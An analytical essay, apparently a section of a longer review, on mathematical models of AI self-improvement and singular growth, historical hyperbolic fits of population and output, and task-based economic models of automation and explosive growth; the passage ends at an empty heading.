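If A grows at the rate dA/dt = f(A) and the integral of 1/f(A) from A's starting value to infinity is finite, growth is singular, meaning that A becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral equals 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time.

He is most interested in the case f(A) = A log A. The integral of 1/f(A) grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so A stays finite at every date. The solution is a double exponential, A₀^(e^t), which eventually grows faster than any ordinary exponential. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and more than a million after three.

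A research community could produce such growth if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the community's size, because people learn a little from one another's work. According to Ord, Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the technological singularity, preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. He thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

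This intermediate range is narrow. Both A^1.001 and A(log A)² grow fast enough to produce a singularity, and even a little duplicated effort would push A log A below the range. Ord admits that the intermediate case would be little more than a footnote if capability really grew continuously.

### Generation time

The equations so far assume that every gain, however small, starts to help at once. In practice a better training method helps the next round of research only after somebody has trained a model with it. Progress then comes in steps, and the size of each step depends on the level reached in the one before:

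A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the stepwise version runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The continuous version becomes infinite after one unit of time, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. Whatever f is, a finite number of finite increases gives a finite value, so a stepwise process can reach infinity by a certain date only if it completes infinitely many steps before then.

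So the length of the steps matters a great deal. Ord calls the time that one turn of the feedback loop takes the generation time, and he proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that all of them together add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in A, added together, exceed every limit.

The first condition, that the generation times have a finite sum, is strict. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach zero too slowly to meet it, because their sum is infinite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, so they do meet it. The second condition, that the total gain grows without limit, is easier to meet, since even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an infinite sum. Speeding up the self-improvement loop therefore matters more for a singularity than enlarging the gains.

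Ord illustrates the theorem with an extreme comparison. In one process the nth step takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, and in the other it takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n. Only the second is singular. But if both start at 1, the first exceeds 10^600 within four steps, or about two units of time, while the second has barely passed 3. The theorem classifies processes by their behavior in the limit, so a non-singular process could be far more dangerous to live through than a singular one.

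*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve in two once artificial computer scientists had doubled the size of the research community. A fixed annual budget buys more of these scientists as computing gets cheaper, and they in turn make its cost fall faster. If one year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human research community at the starting price, the equations reach infinity in a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget they take about eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold because most of the growth comes from the feedback. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations have broken down, and instead predicted at least hundredfold growth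 in the eleven-year case.

Ord simplifies the model so that each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next ones take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and speed becomes infinite at month 48. But if no doubling can take less than 3 months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, and speed has risen only 32-fold by month 48. Even a one-day minimum would allow only eleven doublings by then, a roughly 2,000-fold increase.

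With the 3-month floor, growth after month 45 is only exponential, but speed still increases sixteenfold each year. Computers would become a million times faster within eight years of the start, while a steady doubling every 24 months would take forty years.

Li and colleagues get a similar result from a different equation. They add a fixed delay to Jones's model, so that an improvement enlarges the research workforce only after deployment. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a delay of three months and an r of about 1.39, capability is eventually squared roughly every 6.4 months. Their proof assumes that all feedback is delayed, and additional instant feedback could change the outcome. Instant feedback seems unlikely for the main steps of AI research, since they all take some time.

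A falling doubling time is easy to confuse with a falling generation time. If every step takes a month but the gains per step keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without a singularity. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, for example, would be super-exponential but would not indicate singular growth.

### The choice of measure

Researchers have not agreed on a unit for intelligence, which these models call A. Chalmers had noticed that a logarithmic scale can make an explosion disappear, and Ord shows the extent of this effect. In the double-exponential case, log A grows exponentially and the logarithm of log A grows linearly, so whether progress counts as super-exponential depends on the scale. But if A becomes infinite on a certain date, log A becomes infinite on the same date, so researchers can disagree about which of the two to use and still agree about whether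 growth is singular.

This agreement breaks down when one measure has a maximum and the other does not. Suppose a system makes a mistake in one task out of a hundred, then one in a thousand, and then never. Its average run between mistakes rises from a hundred tasks to a thousand to infinity, but its reliability rises only from 99 percent to 100, so the infinity does not mean that anything impossible has happened. Ord compares this to the infinity that the equations of 1916 contained at the edge of a black hole, which physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates.

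METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Ord points out that this popular measure of AI progress, called the "time horizon", could similarly become infinite in theory for a system that never failed at routine computer work but was poor at learning from experience or thinking creatively. Algorithmic efficiency has the same weakness, because even unlimited compute might leave AI systems short of human ability in subjects where answers can't be graded automatically.

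### Floors, ceilings and phases

How short the generation time could get depends on the loop. Ord estimates that replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades and that designing better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months. Redesigning the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. But the fast loops cover only a small part of AI research. A model that kept rewriting its own scaffold would soon exhaust the gains from better scaffolding, and would then need a change to the model itself. Ord concludes that the generation time very likely has a minimum, but he doesn't estimate it.

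Capability may also have several ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and could not predict some chaotic systems. A larger machine might be more intelligent, but our solar system has only one star to power it, and reaching others would take a long time. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms. Some knowledge may be missing from training data because nobody has written it down. An intelligence explosion could also stall before reaching any of these ceilings because of some limitation in the AI system that began it. People who imagine superintelligence as nearly omniscient are assuming that only the limits on a perfect reasoner matter.

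Ord combines a floor on generation times with a ceiling on capability to describe a path with four phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach the floor, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches the ceiling.

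This path seems more plausible than growth to infinity, but, as Ord points out, it assumes that each turn of the loop improves A by a constant proportion. If each turn added only a constant amount, growth at machine speed would be linear. A longer path could also contain several explosions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a model in which a burst of self-amplifying progress ends when the remaining research becomes too hard, and a new scientific idea can start another.

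Self-improvement could be dangerous even without an explosion in the mathematical sense. Ord notes that AI could leave the shape of the progress curve unchanged but move everything along it ten times faster. Companies and governments would then face a decade of progress every year.

### How early anyone could tell

Li and colleagues study how long an observer watching progress as it happens would need to tell whether acceleration has begun. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and more often as capability rises. This randomness makes the date of an explosion vary but doesn't change the threshold, so explosion is certain when r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Li and colleagues then ask how many improvements the observer must see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5 percent chance of error either way.

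The answer depends on whether progress comes in many small improvements or a few large ones:

| Size of each improvement | Date of explosion, 5 to 95 percent range (months) | Average date of detection (month) | Capability by then | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 3.6 times | 10.1 |
| 10 percent | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 17 times | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 512 times | 1.7 |
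| Tenfold | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 100,000 times | 0.3 |

If each improvement doubles capability, the observer can't be confident until AI software is about 500 times as efficient as at the start. This is also the best case, because the observer sees every improvement and knows both the initial rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. Real observers have to rely on product releases and company statements.

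Li and colleagues call these numbers illustrations, not forecasts. The calculation starts from a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months and takes its values for λ (1.40) and β (1.01) from the September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio and others. A λ above 1 would mean additional researchers help one another more than they duplicate each other's work, contrary to Jones's assumption. The model also ignores limits on capability and the delays that, by Li and colleagues' theorem, would remove the singularity.

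Burtsev's model adds a reason why speed alone is a poor guide to whether AI progress is self-amplifying. By analogy with epidemics, he defines a reproduction number that compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder the remaining research has become. When the number is above 1, each gain produces a larger gain in the next cycle. Spending more money or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing this number, so rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. The number can also rise above 1 well before anyone notices progress speeding up. Sharing between laboratories can raise it too. If two laboratories each reproduce 0.7 of a gain internally and each passes on another 0.4 to the other, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, even though each laboratory's internal number is below 1.

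In Burtsev's model, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence depends heavily on the assumed strength of feedback. It is 72 years with no feedback, about 53 years with feedback too weak to amplify itself, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tries. He chose these strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, because no direct measurements of them exist.

The same gap affects all of these models. They can show that acceleration requires r above 1, or that a singularity requires vanishing generation times, but whether AI research meets those conditions is an empirical question about AI laboratories. Measurements can't fully settle it, because the condition for a singularity concerns the entire future course of f(A), and data cover only the past. Returns that are increasing today may diminish later, or the reverse. Ord nonetheless counts a measured p above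 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to observe than intelligence.

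## What long-run history shows

The loop in these equations, in which a quantity speeds up its own growth, may describe humanity as well as machines. More people have more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. Since 1960, several researchers have looked for the resulting acceleration in estimates of past population and output, and have extended the curve into the future. Their argument for a coming explosion starts from this historical record, while most others start from computers.

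### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, *Science* published a paper by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population roughly doubles each time the number of years left before 2026.87 halves. The curve is a hyperbola, and the growth is singular because N becomes infinite on the date in the title. The formula typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7 percent.

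Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that crowded animals compete, while people can communicate and so cooperate against nature. A larger human population might therefore grow faster. They did not expect the population to become infinite. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster himself did not believe it would, and their paper called for cutting the birth rate by about half.

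The date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The formula gives these values for earlier years:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. It fell behind within the next few years.

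Population growth fell below the rate the formula requires before population itself fell below the curve. The required annual rate is 99 percent divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.6 percent in 1965, 1.9 percent in 1975 and 2.4 percent in 1985. Actual growth averaged 2.0 percent in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s, according to figures in Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Growth peaked in the late 1960s, but population had been above the curve and took more than 25 years to drop below it. By 2020 the formula requires growth of 14 percent a year, more than births could ever supply.

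The same exercise with economic output fails even sooner. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a curve to world output from year 1 to 1973, and the curve reaches infinity on 23 July 2005.

### Kremer on population and ideas

Michael Kremer, an economist, turned the loop between people and ideas into a formal model. Output Y depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

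Y = A p^α

Because land is fixed, α is below 1, and each extra person adds less output than the last. Kremer then borrows an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that population rises when income per person is above subsistence and falls when it is below. Better technology therefore leads to more people, not richer ones. If land's share of output (1 − α) is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. Finally, each person is equally likely to invent something, so technology grows at a rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Together these assumptions give:

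growth rate of population = g p / (1 − α)

In the model, a population twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate, so population follows a hyperbola over time. The model depends on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Inventing a plough, for example, takes the same effort however many farmers copy it.

In Kremer's figures, population rose about 630-fold between 10,000 BC and 1950, from 4 million to 2.5 billion. Its annual growth rate rose about 400-fold, from 0.0045 percent to 1.8 percent. Between those dates, the growth rate tracked population much less closely. Population did not grow in the century of the Mongol invasions, and it fell in the century of the Black Death.

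Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as those of Eurasia and Australia before European ships connected them. Those that started with larger populations had faster growth in both technology and population. This test is valuable because it doesn't depend on a single worldwide curve, but there are only a few such societies, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

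A more general version of the model can also explain why the simpler version breaks down. In the general version, population takes time to respond to higher income, so once technology improves fast enough, income rises ahead of population, and richer parents then choose to have fewer children.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate over runaway projects, doubted that history was one smooth curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides it into periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. His data are 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. In the version he prefers, an adjustable parameter sets how gradually each mode gives way to the next:

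| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This model misses the data by 1.7 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. But the model has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three, so the model would probably fit better even if the hyperbola were closer to the truth.

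Each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If that happens again, the next mode will have a doubling time of about two weeks. Hanson's dates for the next transition range from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumes the modes have in common. In a revised version, Hanson (2000) says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, which is about as much as two past transitions can support.

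The model has also predicted growth poorly since he wrote it. If the farming and industrial parts of the economy were equal in 2020, the economy should have been growing by about 5.5 percent a year and doubling every twelve or thirteen years. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, growing by about 3.7 percent a year.

### Roodman's simulated histories

Smooth curves leave out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) includes them by using stochastic calculus, which adds randomness to ordinary calculus. In Roodman's model, the growth rate of world output can rise with the size of the economy, while random shocks push output up or down and affect everything that follows. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, then ran it thousands of times to produce alternative histories.

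Actual economic output falls mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. When the model starts from 10,000 BC, the median simulated economy becomes infinite in 1527. When it starts from the actual output of 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) reports the same median date and contrasts it with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less.

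These odds hold only if the model is right, and Roodman's own tests suggest that it isn't quite. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The model also predicted 1870 and 1913 poorly, and since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that the model gives even odds of growth reaching 30 percent a year by 2043. The model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7 percent, about double the average of the previous two decades.

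Roodman's better argument comes from economic theory. Standard growth models avoid explosions by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world becomes. Roodman lets the economy invest in technology as it invests in machines and education. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. Investment is now four times as large, so each input rises from two to six and output reaches 36. In the next generation each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764.

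The inputs follow the same sequence as Ord's stepwise example (1, 2, 6, 42) and, for the same reason, never become infinite. Roodman therefore reads the infinity as a sign that growth could become very large before some neglected factor takes over. When he adds natural resources that the economy depletes, the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable. His work supports that conclusion much better than it supports the year 2047.

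### Kurzweil's charts

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" extends the pattern beyond economics. He argues that each stage of evolution or technology provides the tools for the next, so the next arrives sooner. *The Singularity Is Near* illustrates this with a chart of milestones, from the origin of life through language and writing to the personal computer. It plots the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago the first of the two occurred. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line, with the intervals shrinking toward the present.

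The choice of milestones can produce such a line by itself. Suppose someone picks one memorable event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on down to ten. The gaps between them are 900,000 years, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90, which form a straight line. People tend to choose roughly this way because they remember recent events in more detail. A historian in 1500 could therefore have drawn a similar chart that converged on 1500. Kurzweil responded by combining 15 lists from different sources, which guards against one person's bias but not against a bias that all modern authors share.

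Korotayev accepts that the pace of such milestones follows a simple mathematical curve, but he finds no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude near the singular point. He thinks the point more likely marks the end of the acceleration and the start of a long slowdown. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives hyperbolic growth from existing things combining to form new ones, and finds that growth no longer becomes infinite when it happens in separate steps.

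Kurzweil's chart of computing power is much better evidence because it measures one quantity. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys rose enormously over the twentieth century, through several changes of technology, from mechanical switches to microchips. But as Thorstad's objection to Bostrom showed, cheaper calculation does not imply a proportional increase in the ability to do research.

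### The ancient data

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, checked the sources of these curves in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC apparently come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

The studies also share much of their early data, so their agreement provides little independent confirmation. Kremer took most of his premodern figures from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Hanson's series for the period after 10,000 BC comes from the economist Brad DeLong, who built it on Kremer's. For the years before 1500, Angus Maddison's history of world output also draws heavily on the atlas, as What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes.

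An error in one population estimate can change whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. Kremer's table puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, average growth rises from 0.037 percent a year before year 1 to 0.061 percent a year between then and 1500. If the true figure for year 1 was 50 percent higher, at 255 million, growth instead slows from 0.042 to 0.034 percent.

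Garfinkel concludes that growth clearly accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but that almost no evidence shows this was part of an older trend. A one-off jump fits the evidence at least as well. He thinks archaeological estimates from radiocarbon dating are mostly inconclusive, and that the best-grounded data are weak evidence against hyperbolic growth.

In reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but he still preferred a model of continuous acceleration. He argued that a model with several jumps needs more parameters and poorly fits the more reliable data after 1500, because growth kept rising for centuries. He added that the idea of two great revolutions comes partly from the same historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts.

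In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman pointed out that Garfinkel mainly tests whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model. A singularity requires only that the growth rate rise with some positive power of size. Roodman estimates that power at about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. He also grants that acceleration may come in episodes and that the episodes may all be over.

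Garfinkel is right that we cannot tell from the ancient data whether growth was hyperbolic or came in a few jumps. Christiano's point about the data since 1500 is also sound, but those data cover only one great acceleration, whose causes may not recur. In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky calls the past a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair.

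### The broken link between wealth and population

The feedback loop between population, invention and wealth stopped working in its old form during the twentieth century. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *1960* shows that the doubling time of the world economy fell along a nearly straight line until about 1960. Had that trend continued, the doubling time would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half because people in richer countries have fewer children, so extra wealth no longer produces extra inventors.

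AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. A reader of *1960* suggested that people have found another way to "replicate" themselves through machines, and that growth will become hyperbolic again once AI can do research at a human level. Wealth would buy chips, the chips would run artificial researchers, and their discoveries would create more wealth. Unlike birth rates, the supply of machines would not fall as the world got richer.

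The slowdown since 1960 need not be permanent, because the same models that account for steady growth in recent decades imply super-exponential growth if more output leads to more workers. But this argument depends on machines being able to replace human researchers at an affordable cost. No past economy had such machines, so a curve fitted to past economies can't show whether they are possible.

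### Harder ideas and Nordhaus's tests

Even a restored loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of research. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, the figure Thorstad cited against Bostrom, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity for chips therefore fell by nearly 7 percent a year. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

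Falling research productivity is compatible with either acceleration or stagnation, although these findings are often cited against an intelligence explosion. Over those four decades, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while annual research effort doubled only about four times, or roughly five doublings of performance for each doubling of effort. That is far above the threshold of 1 at which a self-contained loop would accelerate. Chip progress did not become explosive because people did most of the research. For the economy as a whole, the paper's estimates imply only about a third of a doubling for each doubling of effort, which is below the threshold.

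In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what official statistics would show if a growth explosion were approaching. One of the two routes he considered was through demand. People would have to spend a growing share of their income on information goods as these became cheaper, until the information sector, which was improving fastest, dominated the economy. He found no shift in spending strong enough to cause this.

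In a supply-side singularity, machines would replace labour, so productivity and wages would grow faster and faster, and capital per unit of output would rise at an accelerating rate. None of these accelerations occurred. Two signs did point towards a singularity, since capital's share of income had risen and information technology made up a growing share of capital, but extrapolating these trends still put the singularity about a century away or more.

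Nordhaus's tests are more useful than a fitted curve because they check the mechanism and can be repeated every year. But they cover a period before AI could do much research, and a sudden improvement in AI could come before the statistics show any trend. His results are evidence against the claim that an economic explosion was already under way, but much weaker evidence about whether one could start later.

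### What extrapolation can establish

The economy once took centuries to double and now takes about two decades, so it would be a mistake to treat the 2 or 3 percent growth of rich countries as a natural limit. This only somewhat weakens Thorstad's claim that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary prediction, because past growth accelerated over thousands of years, while advocates expect the next acceleration to take years or decades.

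Extrapolating these curves cannot tell us when a singularity would occur. The curves described here become infinite in 2004, 2005, 2026 and 2047, and three of those years have passed. The date is also easy to change. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that von Foerster's formula still fits population reasonably well if doomsday is moved to about 2100 and the exponent is changed to 1.17. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated an exponent of about 1.9, nearly twice von Foerster's.

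Roodman argues that even a small amount of trust in his model should raise the odds we give to extreme outcomes, because the model's expected value for future output is infinite. This is a reasonable ground for taking the possibility of very fast growth more seriously. But the infinite expectation comes from the part of the curve that cannot be true, and giving it any weight in a calculation makes that part determine the result.

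## Economic models of a transformed world

If AI companies automated their own research, software could improve very quickly while hospitals, building sites and power stations carried on much as before. The whole economy might then grow at 3 percent a year or at 30 percent, depending on how much these other kinds of work held it back. Economists study this by dividing production into tasks in a model and calculating the effects as machines take over more of them.

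### Tasks and weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. In their model, output requires many different tasks. People do each task until somebody automates it, after which capital (machines, including computers) can do it. How much automation raises output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves output finite.

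The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. If the economy needs n equally important tasks and produces them in amounts X₁ to Xₙ, output is their harmonic mean:

Y = n / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + ... + 1/Xₙ)

When two tasks are each performed at level 1, output is 1. Raising the first task to 10 increases output to 1.8, and raising it to infinity increases output only to 2. If machines could do nine of ten tasks without limit, output would be ten times as large, as in Thorstad's example of a ten-part process. Economists call essential tasks that are hard to automate "weak links" because they limit total output however cheap the other tasks become.

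Charles Jones, whose research model underlies many of the equations for self-improvement, uses software as his example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer. The general formula, for tasks that account for a share s of GDP, is:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

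The 2 percent figure assumes that σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prefer 0.3, which brings the gain below 1 percent. They also apply the formula to all human cognitive work, which they estimate at a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by less than 20 percent if σ is 0.3, raise it by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

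These figures understate the gain, because the formula holds the output of every other task fixed. If machines did all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move into the remaining human tasks. If they were as good at those tasks as the people already there, and σ were 0.3, output would rise by about 48 percent, even before anyone built more machines or invented anything. The software example is a good argument against the idea that infinite productivity in one industry makes everyone infinitely rich, but it is not a forecast of what AI will add to the economy.

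The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown as computing got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies that mostly put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ, because some of the measured substitution comes from automating new tasks.

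Weak links can also explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income even when machines do nearly every task, because the few tasks left to people are scarce and expensive. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, in which industries that improve quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy and slow ones come to dominate it.

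### When the models explode

Aghion and colleagues then consider what happens if machines can do everything. Fully automating goods production is enough to make growth accelerate without limit. Output becomes Y = AK, where K is capital and A is technology, and its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of A plus the share of output invested times A. If the economy invests 20 percent of its output, A starts at 0.5 and technology improves by 2 percent a year, output grows at 12 percent. Once A has doubled, which takes 35 years, output grows at 22 percent. Growth in this model can therefore accelerate forever, but gradually.

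Full automation of research has a stronger effect. If machines produce all new ideas, and existing ideas make new ones easier to find, the model gives singular growth even if people still make all the goods. With σ below 1, explosive growth requires full automation of either goods production or research, but not both, because the last human tasks hold back whichever process they belong to. If σ were exactly 1, automating a large enough part of both would be enough.

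In this model, a superintelligence confined to cognitive work might have only a modest direct effect on output, because physical tasks are essential. It could still transform the economy if it found ways to improve physical work, and Aghion and colleagues show that output would explode if those discoveries came in proportion to its intelligence. They doubt that this must happen, because computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly and face thermodynamic limits. They also share Thorstad's worry that ideas will keep getting harder to find.

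Another objection concerns incentives. Suppose each innovation has one step that machines can do and another that needs human researchers. If machines make the first step almost instant, rivals replace each new product as soon as it appears. Nobody then earns enough from an innovation to pay the researchers, so progress slows.

### How much automation has already done

These limits could matter for decades or only for a few years, depending on how quickly tasks move from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate the past rate of this shift in the American economy and then simulate the future. Their paper is a draft, and the figures here come from the March 2026 version unless otherwise stated.

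Official statistics do not record the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each industry, 100 or more essential tasks that people could do in principle and that the industry already needed in 1950. They also asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task in various years, and averaged the answers. On this measure, machines did about 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

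Jones and Tonetti combine this rate with official data on output, capital and labour, and assume that firms tend to automate the tasks at which human labour is most expensive. This assumption fits Moravec's observation that many tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are easy for machines, and vice versa. Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

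Automating a task does not raise productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine becomes exactly as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti imagine that firms automated no new tasks after 1950, but that the machines already in use improved as they actually did. Productivity growth, meaning the growth in output that extra machines and workers do not account for, averaged 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Without new automation, at least 87 percent of it would have disappeared, because machines would have improved only at a fixed list of tasks, and the tasks left to people would have limited growth in output.

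This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If σ is 0.1, the loss is 57 percent. If σ is 0.5, it is 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. The estimate of past automation matters even more. If tasks moved to machines at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the calculation shows machines improving only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and warn that their numbers may change. In the January version of the paper, they described ChatGPT's estimates as the key "weak link" in their results and found that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth.

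### Two simulated futures

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, research makes machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises. Ideas also get harder to find as they accumulate. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the pace seen in private business, where their advantage over people grew by 3.6 percentage points a year. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where that advantage grew by 9.5 percentage points a year.

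| | AI continues past trends | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | over 6 percent by 2030, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13 percent above the old trend in 2060 | infinite by about 2060 |

Income becomes infinite in the second simulation only if machines can eventually do every essential task, or if the share left to people shrinks towards zero. Jones and Tonetti also try a version in which people must always do 3 percent of tasks. Growth then eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5 percent a year. If AI continues past trends, however, the versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so today's growth figures can't show whether machines will ever be able to do the last few tasks.

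The two simulations differ so much because the feedback in the first is just too weak to sustain itself. Jones and Tonetti measure its strength with one number, which plays the same role as the exponent p in the simple equation for self-improvement. Growth explodes if the number is above 1. It is 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second. A small revision could easily raise the 0.95 above 1, although even then growth would accelerate slowly for a long time.

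In May 2026, Jones presented results showing faster growth, rising to 13 percent in the computer-industry case. He concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly". Still, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Jones also warns that weak links delay AI's benefits but could make its harms arrive sooner. Making an economy richer requires strengthening nearly every link, while an attacker who uses AI to break into the financial system needs to damage only one.

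### The case for explosive growth

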